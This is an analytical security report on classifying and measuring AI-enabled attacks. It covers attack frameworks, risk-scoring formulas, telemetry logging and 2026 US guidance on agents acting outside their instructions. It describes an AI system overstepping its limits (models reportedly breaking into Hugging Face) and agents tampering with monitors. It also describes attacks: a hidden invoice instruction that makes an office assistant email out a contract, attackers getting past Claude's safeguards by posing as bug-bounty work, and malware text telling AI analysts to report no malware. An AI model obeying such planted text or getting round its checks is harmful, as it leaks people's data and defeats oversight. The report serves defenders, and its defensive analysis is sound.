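The score of 100 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the three signals in ARiES is the model's contribution. By design, an attacker who hands most of the work to a model will tend to score highly. Guru and colleagues checked for a different possible bias by removing technical sophistication from the score. The ranking of the 832 accounts barely changed, and the top six stayed in the same order. They describe no similar check for the model's contribution, which is the signal that matters for a claim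 about orchestration.

GTG-1002 is also only one case. A better test would compare attackers who used nearly the same techniques but gave the model different amounts of freedom, looking at how many victims each group reached, how long the intrusions took and how often they succeeded. If the more autonomous attacks did much more damage, a list of techniques would be leaving out something important.

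Still, there is a good argument for a narrower version of the claim. Two intruders could use the same 30 techniques, one spending three weeks at a keyboard to break into a single company and the other having agents break into 30 companies over a weekend. Their ATT&CK profiles would be identical, because a profile doesn't record speed, the number of targets or how much of the work a person did. All three affect how quickly defenders need to act and whom they should warn.

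Technique lists have never covered autonomy or orchestration. Computer worms spread from machine to machine without an operator long before language models existed, and MITRE has no technique for how well a team of human attackers is organised. A technique describes one step of an attack, while orchestration is how the attacker joins the steps together. AI agents are new in that they can read an error message and try something else, whereas a worm follows a plan its author wrote in advance.

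ATT&CK's campaign entries can describe how much of an attack was automated. The entry for GTG-1002, for example, states that the agents worked "with minimal human involvement". But this description is free text, so an analyst can't filter campaigns by it or count how many were mostly automated.

Anthropic wants MITRE to add categories that cut across techniques and describe autonomous behaviour, and the two organisations were discussing this in June. Such a category would suit orchestration better than another technique would, because it could show how much the model did on its own without presenting that as an extra step in the attack. Version 20 came out four months later, and none of the new techniques that Rees and 三村 name is about orchestration.

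### Evidence from Verizon, Google and CrowdStrike

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a widely read annual review of security incidents, contains some of the same findings about attackers' use of AI, but it doesn't independently confirm them because Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data behind its own study. Anthropic then added a twelfth month for the longer version of that study.

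Google's threat-intelligence reports are a separate source of evidence. MITRE took its APT42 example from the February 2026 report and cites the same report for attackers' use of AI to write deceptive material. Finding email addresses and writing to people are both early steps in an attack, which fits Anthropic's finding that most use of AI is preparation. But examples from particular groups can't confirm a figure like 69%. They are more useful to an organisation that expects to be targeted by one of those groups, such as a think tank that works on Korea.

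CrowdStrike, which sells security software, also sees AI mainly as a way to carry out familiar attacks faster. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes the company's Adam Meyers as saying that attackers used AI in 2025 "to accelerate and optimize their existing techniques". CrowdStrike reports that operations by AI-enabled attackers grew 89% that year. This figure doesn't measure growth in attacks overall, because when an established criminal group starts using a chatbot, its operations are added to the AI-enabled total even if it attacks no more companies than before.

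More recent reporting describes greater use of agents. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that state-linked and criminal groups now use automation and agentic tools to find new victims and get around traditional defences. Anthropic's data end in March 2026, so they may already understate how often attackers let a model act inside a network.

The findings are fairly consistent across the sources. Most attackers use AI to carry out techniques already in ATT&CK. A small number let AI run large parts of an intrusion. These intrusions also use mostly old techniques, but their pace and number of simultaneous targets are new for attacks that adapt as they proceed.

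### What the victim can see

An AI provider and a victim see different evidence of the same attack. The provider has the prompts and the model's answers, but may never learn whether the attack worked. The victim has records of logins, commands and network connections, but little evidence of whether a person or a model produced them.

The breach of Mexican government systems shows how hard it is for a victim to establish that attackers used AI. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that they got past Claude's safeguards by presenting their requests as work for a bug bounty, which pays people to find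 security flaws. They reached about 195 million taxpayer records at the federal tax authority. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so many of these records must be duplicates, old entries or records of companies.

The security company Gambit discovered the attack because the attacker had left logs of conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. Gambit estimated that AI generated and executed about 75% of the remote commands, according to TechRadar. Such a figure would be very hard to calculate from the agencies' own records, since a command looks the same in a log whether a model or a person wrote it. Even with the conversations available, accounts differ on whether the attacker was one person or a small group.

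Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a similar experience with related intrusions in Latin America. It traced the use of AI to a troubleshooting interface on the attackers' own systems. In both cases the best evidence existed because the attackers were careless, and a more careful group would have left much less.

A victim usually has only an attack's speed and volume as evidence of whether it used AI. Suppose an attacker uses a stolen account at the example firm to list every colleague in the directory, try 300 shared folders and connect to 40 servers in three minutes. No person works that fast, so the attack is automated, but it could be the work of an ordinary script, which attackers have used for decades.

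Adaptation is a somewhat better sign. If several commands fail with different errors and a corrected version of each follows two seconds later, a model is a plausible explanation. It isn't proof, because a well-written script can handle errors its author expected. The firm's own coding agents also work this way, so an analyst would first have to rule them out. An attacker who knows speed attracts attention can tell the agent to wait between steps.

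Malware that contacts a model from the victim's machine, as LAMEHUG did, leaves clearer evidence, but the SesameOp case shows that traffic to an AI company doesn't prove a model was involved.

The example firm should classify each attack by its techniques and record the use of AI in a separate field, along with the evidence. An attacker's prompts or a provider's report would support "confirmed", and unusual speed and adaptation would support "suspected". Most cases will be "unknown", and the team should not enter "no" just because it found no evidence of AI use.

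## From a category to an estimate of risk

Knowing an attack's category isn't enough for the example firm to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose the firm also has a website chatbot that answers customers' questions from public pages and has no other tools. Both the chatbot and the office assistant are exposed to indirect prompt injection, which has the same ATLAS identifier in each case. Planted text could make the chatbot give a customer a wrong answer, but it could make the assistant send out a contract.

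### What a category leaves out

A risk estimate requires facts about the particular system: its exposure, the likelihood of a successful attack, the impact, and the controls already in place. Exposure means how easily an attacker can reach the weakness. The office assistant is highly exposed because anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text that it will read. NIST separates likelihood into how often somebody attempts an attack and how often an attempt does harm. Impact depends on what the assistant can open, so it is greater for a lawyer's mailbox than for a trainee's. Controls can change all of these. For example, a mail filter reduces the number of planted instructions that reach the assistant, and a block on sending mail outside the organization limits the harm they can do.

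Framework labels can't replace this information. ATLAS's maturity levels give some indication of likelihood because they show whether attackers have used a technique, but MITRE gives each technique the same label for every organisation.

### Ordinal scores

The commonest way to combine these facts is to rate each one low, medium or high, turn the ratings into numbers, and multiply. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, did this for a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. They used MAESTRO's layers to list ten threats, then rated each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for likelihood (P), impact (I) and exploitability (E), which is how easily an attacker could carry it out:

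R = P × I × E

Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker floods the agent with data, received the maximum score of 27. Three threats scored 18, four scored 12 and two scored 9. The ten threats share only four scores, so the method doesn't establish which of the four threats at 12 to deal with first. Zambare and colleagues describe a score of 9 as high priority in an illustration of the formula, and all ten threats meet that standard.

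Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 is also only a convention, because "high" is worse than "medium" but nobody has measured by how much. With those numbers, a threat rated high, high and low scores 9 and ranks above one rated medium on all three factors, which scores 8. If the researchers had numbered the levels 1, 3 and 4, the scores would be 16 and 27, and the order would reverse. Likelihood and exploitability also overlap, because attackers tend to choose easy attacks, so the score may count an attack's ease twice.

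The researchers tested resource exhaustion by replaying recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, and the agent's updates slowed down. This is good evidence that the attack works on their prototype, but it doesn't show how often anyone would try it. They rated that frequency "high" by judgement.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is a more elaborate ordinal method. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security vendor Spektion still gives that as the version in mid-2026. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard method for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

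Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

To get the factor sum, an assessor scores ten properties of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and how long it keeps memories, as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the scores. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

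Suppose an assessor gives the invoice attack on the office assistant a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant scores 1 each for autonomy, natural-language control, use of context, unpredictability and lasting memory, and 0.5 each for tools, opacity and changes of identity, for a factor sum of 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 6.0) × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 2.5. The final score is 8.5 with no effective controls, which OWASP classes as high, and 5.7 with strong controls, which is medium.

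OWASP chose the 0.67 multiplier for strong controls by consensus and describes it as provisional until organisations report how well their controls work. The multiplier reduces the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, and the high band starts at 7.0, so no flaw with strong controls can score as high or critical, however much damage would follow if the controls failed.

The scores also bunch together at the top. Seven of the first eight worked examples in OWASP's guide come out as critical (9.0 or more), although only three of the eight start with a critical CVSS score. This is partly because OWASP chose serious scenarios and assumed weak controls. But OWASP also tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a firm with findings like these would have seven tied for top priority. OWASP warns users not to average the scores, because a step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase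 in harm as one from 9 to 10.

### Expected loss in money

Estimating risk in money avoids arbitrary scales, because $200,000 is twice $100,000 for every assessor. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts AI threats into nine domains and links them to kinds of loss so that companies can make such estimates. Huwyler argues that scales of low, medium and high give arbitrary and inconsistent results, and leave a company unable to decide how much to hold in reserve or whether a control is worth its price.

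An established way to do this, which he mentions as background to his own method, is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It estimates how often a loss happens and how large it is. For an attack, the frequency of loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed:

Expected annual loss = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the office assistant faces 12 serious injection attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the firm $400,000. The expected loss is 12 × 0.05 × $400,000, or $240,000 a year. In the table, only the success rate changes.

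| Success rate | Expected successes per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | $48,000 |
| 5% | 0.6 | $240,000 |
| 30% | 3.6 | $1,440,000 |

All of these inputs are invented, so the firm shouldn't put $240,000 in its budget. The useful result is how widely the estimate varies. Success rates of 1% and 30% are both believable for an untested assistant, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 30.

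An expected loss is also an average that no actual year will match. At a 5% success rate, the firm has a 54% chance of a year with no successful attack (0.95¹²), a 34% chance of one success and about a 12% chance of two or more. It would lose nothing in most years and at least $400,000 in the others. To cover its losses in 95% of years, the firm would need $800,000 in reserve, more than three times the expected loss.

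Real losses vary in size, so Huwyler's own method uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws frequencies and losses at random from estimated ranges many thousands of times and totals the losses for each simulated year. The results depend on those estimates. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring method based on likelihood multiplied by impact, shows how a simulation can give a false impression of precision. Its simulated scores for attackers' use of AI against infrastructure have a median of 0.511 and a 90th percentile of 0.525, a difference of less than 3%. The spread is this narrow because of the probability distributions that the researchers guessed for the inputs, and wider distributions would have produced a wider spread.

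Huwyler's method therefore also depends on expert judgement, but it makes the judgement easier to check. Unlike a score of 18, an estimate of 3.6 successful attacks a year can be compared with the number that occur, and three years without one would give the firm good reason to doubt the estimate.

A rough estimate may also be enough for a particular decision. Suppose the firm considers requiring human approval for the assistant's 1,000 outside emails a day. If each check takes 20 seconds and an hour of staff time costs $50, approval costs about $69,000 over a year of 250 working days. If approval would stop half of the successful attacks, it would save $120,000 a year at an attack success rate of 5%, but only $24,000 at 1%. It breaks even at about 3%, so the firm only has to find out whether the true rate is above or below that.

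### Scores that rank cases for attention

A security team often has a smaller question than the annual loss, which is what to look at first. For this, many tools add up weighted factors. *CART* (2026), a system that tests language models automatically and adapts its attacks as it goes, ranks the failures it finds for human review:

Score = w₁ × severity + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × reproducibility + w₄ × confidence

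Blast radius means how far the damage could spread. The weights add up to 1, and each factor has a maximum of 5 after the system rescales confidence. With equal weights, a failure that has 5 for severity and blast radius but only 1 for reproducibility and confidence scores 3. This keeps it in the middle of the queue, where a person will probably look at it even though it might be a fluke. Anthropic's ARiES score for banned accounts also adds up its signals.

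Some methods add factors first and then multiply. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a threat-intelligence platform for the Model Context Protocol, takes a weighted sum of four factors and multiplies it by 1.20 for attacks on the meaning of text, 1.15 for attacks that chain tools together, and 1.10 for threats that are hard to observe. It caps the result at 10. If all three multipliers apply, they raise the sum by about 52%, so every such threat with a sum above roughly 6.6 out of 10 gets the maximum score, which removes differences among the threats that most need ranking.

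There is some evidence that ranking helps analysts. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, trained a model to predict the severity of vulnerabilities and used its scores to send alerts to high-, medium- and low-priority queues. In a two-week trial with 16 analysts and 412 incidents, the average time before someone acted on an alert fell from 37 minutes to 28. The false alarm rate didn't change significantly.

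That result supports using the score to organise work, but is weaker evidence that the score measures risk. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.63 between the model's scores and CVSS base scores, but they trained the model on a composite score that gives half its weight to the CVSS base score, so some agreement was expected.

### When one factor is zero

Adding the factors can give a very different result from multiplying them when one factor is zero. In the table below, the firm has rated three threats from 0 to 5 on each factor.

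| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Exposure | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 11 |
| Theft of the model's weights from the firm | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Instruction planted in the assistant's memory | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Multiplying removes both of the lower threats and adding keeps both, so neither method handles the whole table correctly. Multiplying is right to remove the theft of model weights, because the firm uses an outside provider's model and has no copy of the weights to steal. But the firm entered zero for planted memories because it had no record of an attempt, which may only mean that nobody has looked. Multiplying therefore shows no risk from planted memories when the risk is actually unknown.

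Multiplying the factors makes sense for estimating expected harm, because a loss requires an attempt, a success and something to lose, and is zero if any of these is missing. For choosing which cases to examine, the factors can be added instead, because each is a separate reason to look, and a high impact is still a good reason when the likelihood is unknown. But the sum doesn't measure harm, since stealing weights that aren't there scores 7 points even though it causes no loss.

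Foundjem and colleagues quote an older version of CVSS that multiplies its result by zero if a flaw has no impact. Their own formula adds half the CVSS base score, 0.3 times exploitability and 0.2 times impact. A flaw with an exploitability of 8.6 and no impact therefore scores 0 under that version of CVSS and about 2.6 under their formula.

A better approach is to record "none" and "unknown" separately. *CAPE* (2026), a method for deciding which software flaws to fix first, sets a flaw's priority to zero if the affected component is absent. If a value is missing, the method shares its weight among the remaining factors. With equal weights, this would give planted memories in the table an average of 4.5, from impact and exposure alone, and the invoice attack 3.7. Planted memories, the threat the firm knows least about, would move to the top. That ranking is sensible for deciding what to investigate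 next, but it is a poor basis for a budget.

The 1-to-3 scale that Zambare and colleagues use avoids accidental zeros because its lowest rating is 1. But this also means a firm can't use it to rule anything out, so even the theft of model weights it doesn't have would get a positive score.

### Incident databases and vulnerability records

Likelihood is usually the hardest input to find. An obvious source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Huwyler classified 133 incidents from it, reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable output for 36 (27%) and the supply chain for seven (5%).

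These are shares of reported incidents, but the firm needs a rate. To calculate one, it would have to divide the number of incidents by the number of organisations using similar systems over the same period, including those that had no incidents, and nobody has that second number. The misuse category is also very broad, since it includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as prompt injection.

Under-reporting also distorts the shares, as it does in ATLAS's case studies, because a contract leak may never become public, while a deepfake of a politician is public from the start. Huwyler suspects that bias and declining model accuracy rarely appear in the database because companies don't disclose internal failures. The methods section of his paper lists unreliable output and bias as the most prevalent failures, but the results section puts misuse far ahead.

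The choice of which reports to count can matter even more. Foundjem and colleagues searched the same database for attacks and got 254 results from 2018 to 2024. Only 18 matched techniques in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left 12. A firm that counted the search results without reading the reports could base its estimate on 254 attacks instead of 12.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives identifiers to publicly known flaws, but an entry doesn't show how many people have exploited the flaw. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE number but no known victims. A fault in one company's own agent, such as the accounting agent's loop, wouldn't normally get a number.

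CVE counts also depend on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities. Foundjem and colleagues found 897 different CVE numbers in discussions of 94 machine-learning projects on GitHub, and acknowledge that raw counts may highlight common tools rather than the most vulnerable ones. They propose dividing each tool's counts by its total number of reported incidents. This would show which kinds of problem a tool has, but not the chance of an attack on one installation, because the calculation still doesn't include the number of installations.

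### Success rates from red teams

A red team can supply one of the missing inputs by attacking the system and counting how often the attacks succeed. Foundjem and colleagues collected older laboratory results, mostly for image classifiers and malware detectors, in which success rates range from about 2% to 100%. Both extremes come from the same 2021 study of medical images, but they involve different types of model and different diagnoses. Because rates vary this much, the firm can't use a rate measured on another product and has to test its own assistant.

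Even a test of the right system leaves much uncertainty. If 5 of 100 trial injections succeed, the true rate could reasonably be from about 2% to 11%. With the firm's other inputs, that range gives an expected loss of roughly $100,000 to $530,000 a year.

The success rate also has to refer to the same unit as the number of attempts. Suppose the red team's 5% is the chance that a single email works, but each of the 12 yearly attempts is a campaign of 20 emails. If the emails succeed or fail independently, a campaign has a 64% chance of success (1 − 0.95²⁰). The expected loss then rises from $240,000 to about $3.1 million, assuming a campaign steals at most one contract. Foundjem and colleagues similarly describe the success of model extraction as rising with the number of queries an attacker can make.

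A red team's success rate measures the chance that an attack succeeds once someone tries it. Even an accurate rate doesn't show how often criminals will try, because the firm commissions the red team's attempts. Testers who succeed in 30 of 100 attempts haven't shown that criminals will attack the firm even once. Testers may also know more about the system than an outsider would, which raises their success rate, or have only a week to work on it, which lowers it.

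### Surveys and the firm's own count

Researchers survey organisations to find out how often attacks happen, but many organisations don't know. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security products, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31% didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months. The company's press release incorrectly gives this figure as "over a third".

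The survey needs some caution because it comes from a vendor that benefits if customers worry about undetected breaches. The "don't know" answers still show a problem that any survey would have. If 20% reported a breach and 31% didn't know, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 51%, even if everyone else answered correctly. That range also excludes breaches at organisations that wrongly reported none.

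HiddenLayer also reports that 53% of respondents admitted withholding breach reports for fear of a backlash. This suggests that public databases miss many cases, though not necessarily 53% of them, since a respondent who withheld one report may have made several others. In the same survey, agents account for one in eight reported AI breaches, a share with the same missing denominator as Huwyler's. It could rise because agents are becoming more dangerous or because more companies use them.

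The firm's own systems are a better source for the number of attempts than any of these, because the firm at least knows how many items the assistant reads. But it can't find attempts this rare by checking a random sample. If an analyst read 3,000 of the day's 1,000,000 items and found no planted instructions, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 items a day. Such a check would almost certainly miss twelve serious attempts among the some 250 million items in a working year. The firm has to find them through records and analytics, and its estimate will be too low by the number of attempts those methods miss.

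## What a security team has to record

To find a dozen injection attempts among 250 million items a year, the example firm needs records of what the office assistant read, what it did next and whose permissions it used. No single system keeps all of this. The mail server records each message the assistant sent, but not the text that led to it. The harness holds that text while the model works, then discards it unless the engineers chose to save it.

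### What ATLAS recommends

The logging mitigation in ATLAS is AML.M0024, AI Telemetry Logging. MITRE recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every deployed model. For agents, it adds the intermediate steps of their actions and decisions, their data access and tool use, any installation commands, and the agent's identity. MITRE also suggests that logging deters attackers who want to stay unnoticed, but cites no evidence for this.

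The entry is only two short paragraphs and doesn't specify field names, a retention period or who may read the logs, so a team has to settle such details itself. Other mitigations fill some of the gaps. MITRE recommends logging guardrail decisions, recording the source of every change to an agent's memory, and keeping earlier good versions of that memory. If a planted sentence turns up in the office assistant's memory, the team can find the email it came from and restore the version saved before it was added.

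### The layers of telemetry

The firm can collect records at seven layers, and each has a blind spot.

| Layer | What to record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs, reasoning text, model version | What the model read and produced | Whether a tool did what the model requested |
| Harness | Retrieved text with its source, tool calls with arguments, approvals, memory writes | How a request led to an action | What happens inside a tool's own code |
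| Identity | Tokens, delegated permissions, service accounts | Whose access the agent used, and on which system | Why the agent used it |
| Host | Programs started, files changed, packages installed | Commands and tampering on a machine | Actions inside cloud services |
| Network | Destinations, times, volumes | Unexpected connections | Encrypted content, and theft through approved sites |
| Usage and cost | Tokens, calls and spending for each key | Runaway loops and stolen keys | Slow theft, and the cause of a spike |
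| Artefacts | Hashes of model files, component lists, tool versions | Which versions were running | Harmful code in a version the publisher released |

The harness assembles the model's input, and it has to record the source of each item before joining them, because nobody can reliably tell from the finished input which sentence came from which email. This record distinguishes the harness layer from the model layer, though the two look alike.

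An analyst needs the names of both the assistant and the employee it was working for, but which names are logged depends on the kind of account the assistant uses. With a delegated token, the assistant acts for one employee within a list of permissions, and the file store may log the action under that employee's name alone. With a service account, which belongs to the software, the log names the assistant but not which of the 2,000 employees it was working for. Delegation also limits the damage if the firm follows MITRE's advice never to give an agent acting for a user permissions that the user lacks.

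Host records are most useful for agents that can run commands. In an ATLAS exercise, researchers from HiddenLayer built a web page that made the OpenClaw agent run a script that planted instructions in the prompts for the agent's later sessions. Host records would probably show the script starting and a file changing. A model log from a later session would show the instructions but not how they got there.

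The network layer has the largest gap for this kind of attack. When Mandiant's testers had an assistant upload code to GitHub, the encrypted traffic would have looked much like any developer's upload. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's list of telemetry to collect from agents includes token use, calls between applications, access to sensitive assets and outgoing traffic. The list does not include retrieved text, which is where an indirect injection arrives.

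Artefact records show whether the firm was running the bad version. With a component list that included version numbers, a Postmark customer could have checked within minutes whether postmark-mcp 1.0.16 was installed. MITRE also recommends verifying checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum would not have caught the counterfeit server, because the file was exactly what its publisher had uploaded. For its rented model, the firm can record only the name, version and date of use.

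### One request, field by field

Suppose a buyer asks the office assistant to summarise the latest invoice from a packaging supplier, and a stranger has sent a fake invoice with the hidden line about the contract. A full record of the request would look like this, except that this example leaves out the other texts the assistant read.

| Field | Value | In an ordinary chat log? | What it tells the analyst |
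|---|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 09:14:02, request 48213 | Time only | Which of the steps below belong together |
| Employee | A buyer in purchasing | Yes | Who asked |
| Request | Summarise the latest packaging invoice | Yes | What the employee wanted |
| Software | Assistant 3.2, with the model's name and version | Sometimes | Which version to test |
| First tool call | Search the mailbox for "packaging invoice" | No | It fits the request |
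| Retrieved text | All text in the PDF, including the hidden line | No | **It contains an instruction** |
| Source of the text | Attachment to message 7719, from an outside sender | No | **A stranger wrote it** |
| Second tool call | Search files for "latest contract" and open contract 081 | No | **Nobody asked for this** |
| Third tool call | Email contract 081 to an outside address | No | **The contract left the firm** |
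| Credential | Token for the buyer's account, allowing it to read mail and files and send mail | No | What else was within reach |
| Guardrail and approval | Content check passed, no human approval required | No | Which controls failed or were missing |
| Memory writes | None | No | Nothing remains for later sessions |
| Usage | 4 model calls, 11,300 tokens | Sometimes | Little, because the total is ordinary |
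| Answer | The invoice's total and due date | Yes | Nothing unusual |

A log of the conversation alone shows an employee asking about an invoice and getting a correct answer. The four fields in bold show the attack, and an ordinary chat log includes none of them.

They are also much stronger evidence together than separately. Many harmless documents contain instructions, such as a supplier's request to forward an invoice to the accounts department, and an email to an outside address is normal for a buyer. This record is suspicious because of the order of events. Text from a stranger contains an instruction to send a contract, and the assistant then makes two tool calls that the employee's request doesn't explain. An analytic can look for that sequence only if all the steps carry the same request number.

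The harness should save the text exactly as the model received it. A screenshot of the page would not show white text on a white background, and logging software that cleans up text might strip the invisible Unicode characters that some attackers use. The harness should also record tool calls that a guardrail or a person refused. If it had blocked the third call, the refused email would be the best evidence of an attempt, and the firm needs to count attempts to estimate its risk.

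### Shared formats

Different products record these fields under different names, and two projects are trying to standardise them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software telemetry, records each operation as a span, with its start, its end and the operation that caused it. The spans from one request form a trace, like the rows in the table. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define one kind of span for a call in which a model writes a response or requests a tool call. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 of the conventions added details of tool calls, 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, and 1.40 added a span for retrieval.

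These conventions are still unfinished. Rubin Lake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* notes that OpenTelemetry moved its AI definitions from its main collection to a separate repository in June 2026. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the new repository had no official release by 21 August and still labelled the conventions "Development".

Field names that are still changing can break an analytic without anyone noticing. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a rule that filters on the old name would match nothing in newer records and raise no error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that tools using version 1.36 or earlier should keep that version as the default, so two products in the same firm may use different names for the same thing.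 A firm can still adopt the conventions if it stores the version number with each record and translates the names in one place.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events, from logins to firewall alerts. According to AWS, version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations with fields for the model, the token count and the role of each message. The profile's description in the development version of 1.9.0 also covers retrieval systems and agents, according to lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party copy of the schema.

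OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* instead records an agent's tool use under an existing OCSF class, API Activity, so a security team can search agent events with the tools it already has. The fit is a little awkward because the class is meant for creating, reading, updating and deleting things, and sending an email isn't obviously any of these.

Engineers can use OpenTelemetry traces to follow a slow or failed request, while the security team can use OCSF to view the assistant's actions alongside logins and mail records. Neither format guarantees that the harness saves retrieved text and its source, so the firm still has to check that those fields are filled in.

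### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

After an alert, an analyst might ask the assistant why it sent the contract. The assistant would generate a fluent new answer rather than retrieve a record of what happened. The planted instruction may still be in the conversation and can affect this answer as it affected the tool calls. An attacker could also instruct the model to say that the employee had approved the email.

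The reasoning text that some models write before they act is better evidence because it dates from the time of the action. But it still comes from a model that may have been following an attacker's instructions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a similar view in its *Logging Reference Architecture*, an August 2026 guide for federal agencies. The guide treats AI output as derived data rather than an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

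Harness logs are more reliable because ordinary software writes them. But the harness records the request it sent to a tool, which may differ from what the tool did. In the Postmark case, a customer who checked the harness log and their company's mail server would have missed the hidden copy, because Postmark's service delivered the mail and held the record of it.

The receiving system's record is valuable because neither the agent nor the tool writes it, but it doesn't show why an action happened. A mail server's log might show that a contract went out at 09:14:09 under a buyer's name, which could result from an injection, a dishonest buyer or a mistake. To tell these apart, the analyst has to match the log with the harness's record, which requires accurate clocks on both systems and, ideally, the same request number in both logs.

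Logs stay independent only if the assistant can't change them. The assistant's credentials should allow the harness to add records but never to edit or delete them, and the people who administer the assistant should not administer the log store. It is also wise to keep the logs out of the files the assistant can search, because they contain every planted instruction it has read, and a search could lead it to read one again.

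Security tools that use AI face the same danger when they read these logs. ATLAS includes malware called Skynet, which contained text telling any AI analyst to report finding no malware. Check Point, the security company that found the malware, tested the text on several models and it didn't work, but a better-written version might.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

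The guidance is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA describes the main concern more narrowly, as unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards and other non-public, high-risk systems. OpenAI's models fit that description when they broke into Hugging Face, but the office assistant doesn't.

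The central term, "SI control incident", means that one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to limit the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face intrusion was.

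For detection, the agencies recommend monitoring at the model, harness, host and network layers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises their advice. Operators should monitor an agent's actions, reasoning and outputs, deny it access to the monitors and logs, and assume that its output may contain attacks on the monitors. They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which an investigator can reconstruct the agent's steps, including rejected tool calls. People should verify key facts, and any AI used to cross-check them should come from a different model family. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

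### Does the guidance leave out identity and injected agents?

The sharpest criticism comes from the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a company that sells incident response, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article objects that the four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the tokens, permission grants and service accounts through which a deployed agent acts. It also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes agents that act on an injected prompt.

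The complaint about identity is right about the list of layers, but the agencies do address the subject. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to limit each agent's access to what its task requires, and name credential management among the basic preparations. National Law Review's summary includes revoking any credentials an agent has accessed, and ExecutiveGov notes a reference to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. But the agencies don't name identity records as a source of detection. That omission matters for a firm like the one with the office assistant, because those records may be the only ones it controls.

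The complaint about injection is accurate. A footnote says the agencies count actions caused by an adversarial prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The invoice attack therefore falls outside the definition, but it is still a cybersecurity incident under the older definition that the agencies quote. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its general incident-response guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction.

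The exclusion causes a practical problem, though, because nobody knows whether the agent was instructed when the alert arrives. The analyst finds out by reading the retrieved text and the tool calls, so a firm has to collect the same records for both kinds of incident before it can use the definition.

Mitiga's officer also argues that the guidance offers little to outside victims, who made up a large part of the summer's cases and were not training or evaluating anything. This criticism is mostly fair. The guidance includes instructions for labs to notify affected parties and set up channels for receiving their reports, but none for victims about their own logs.

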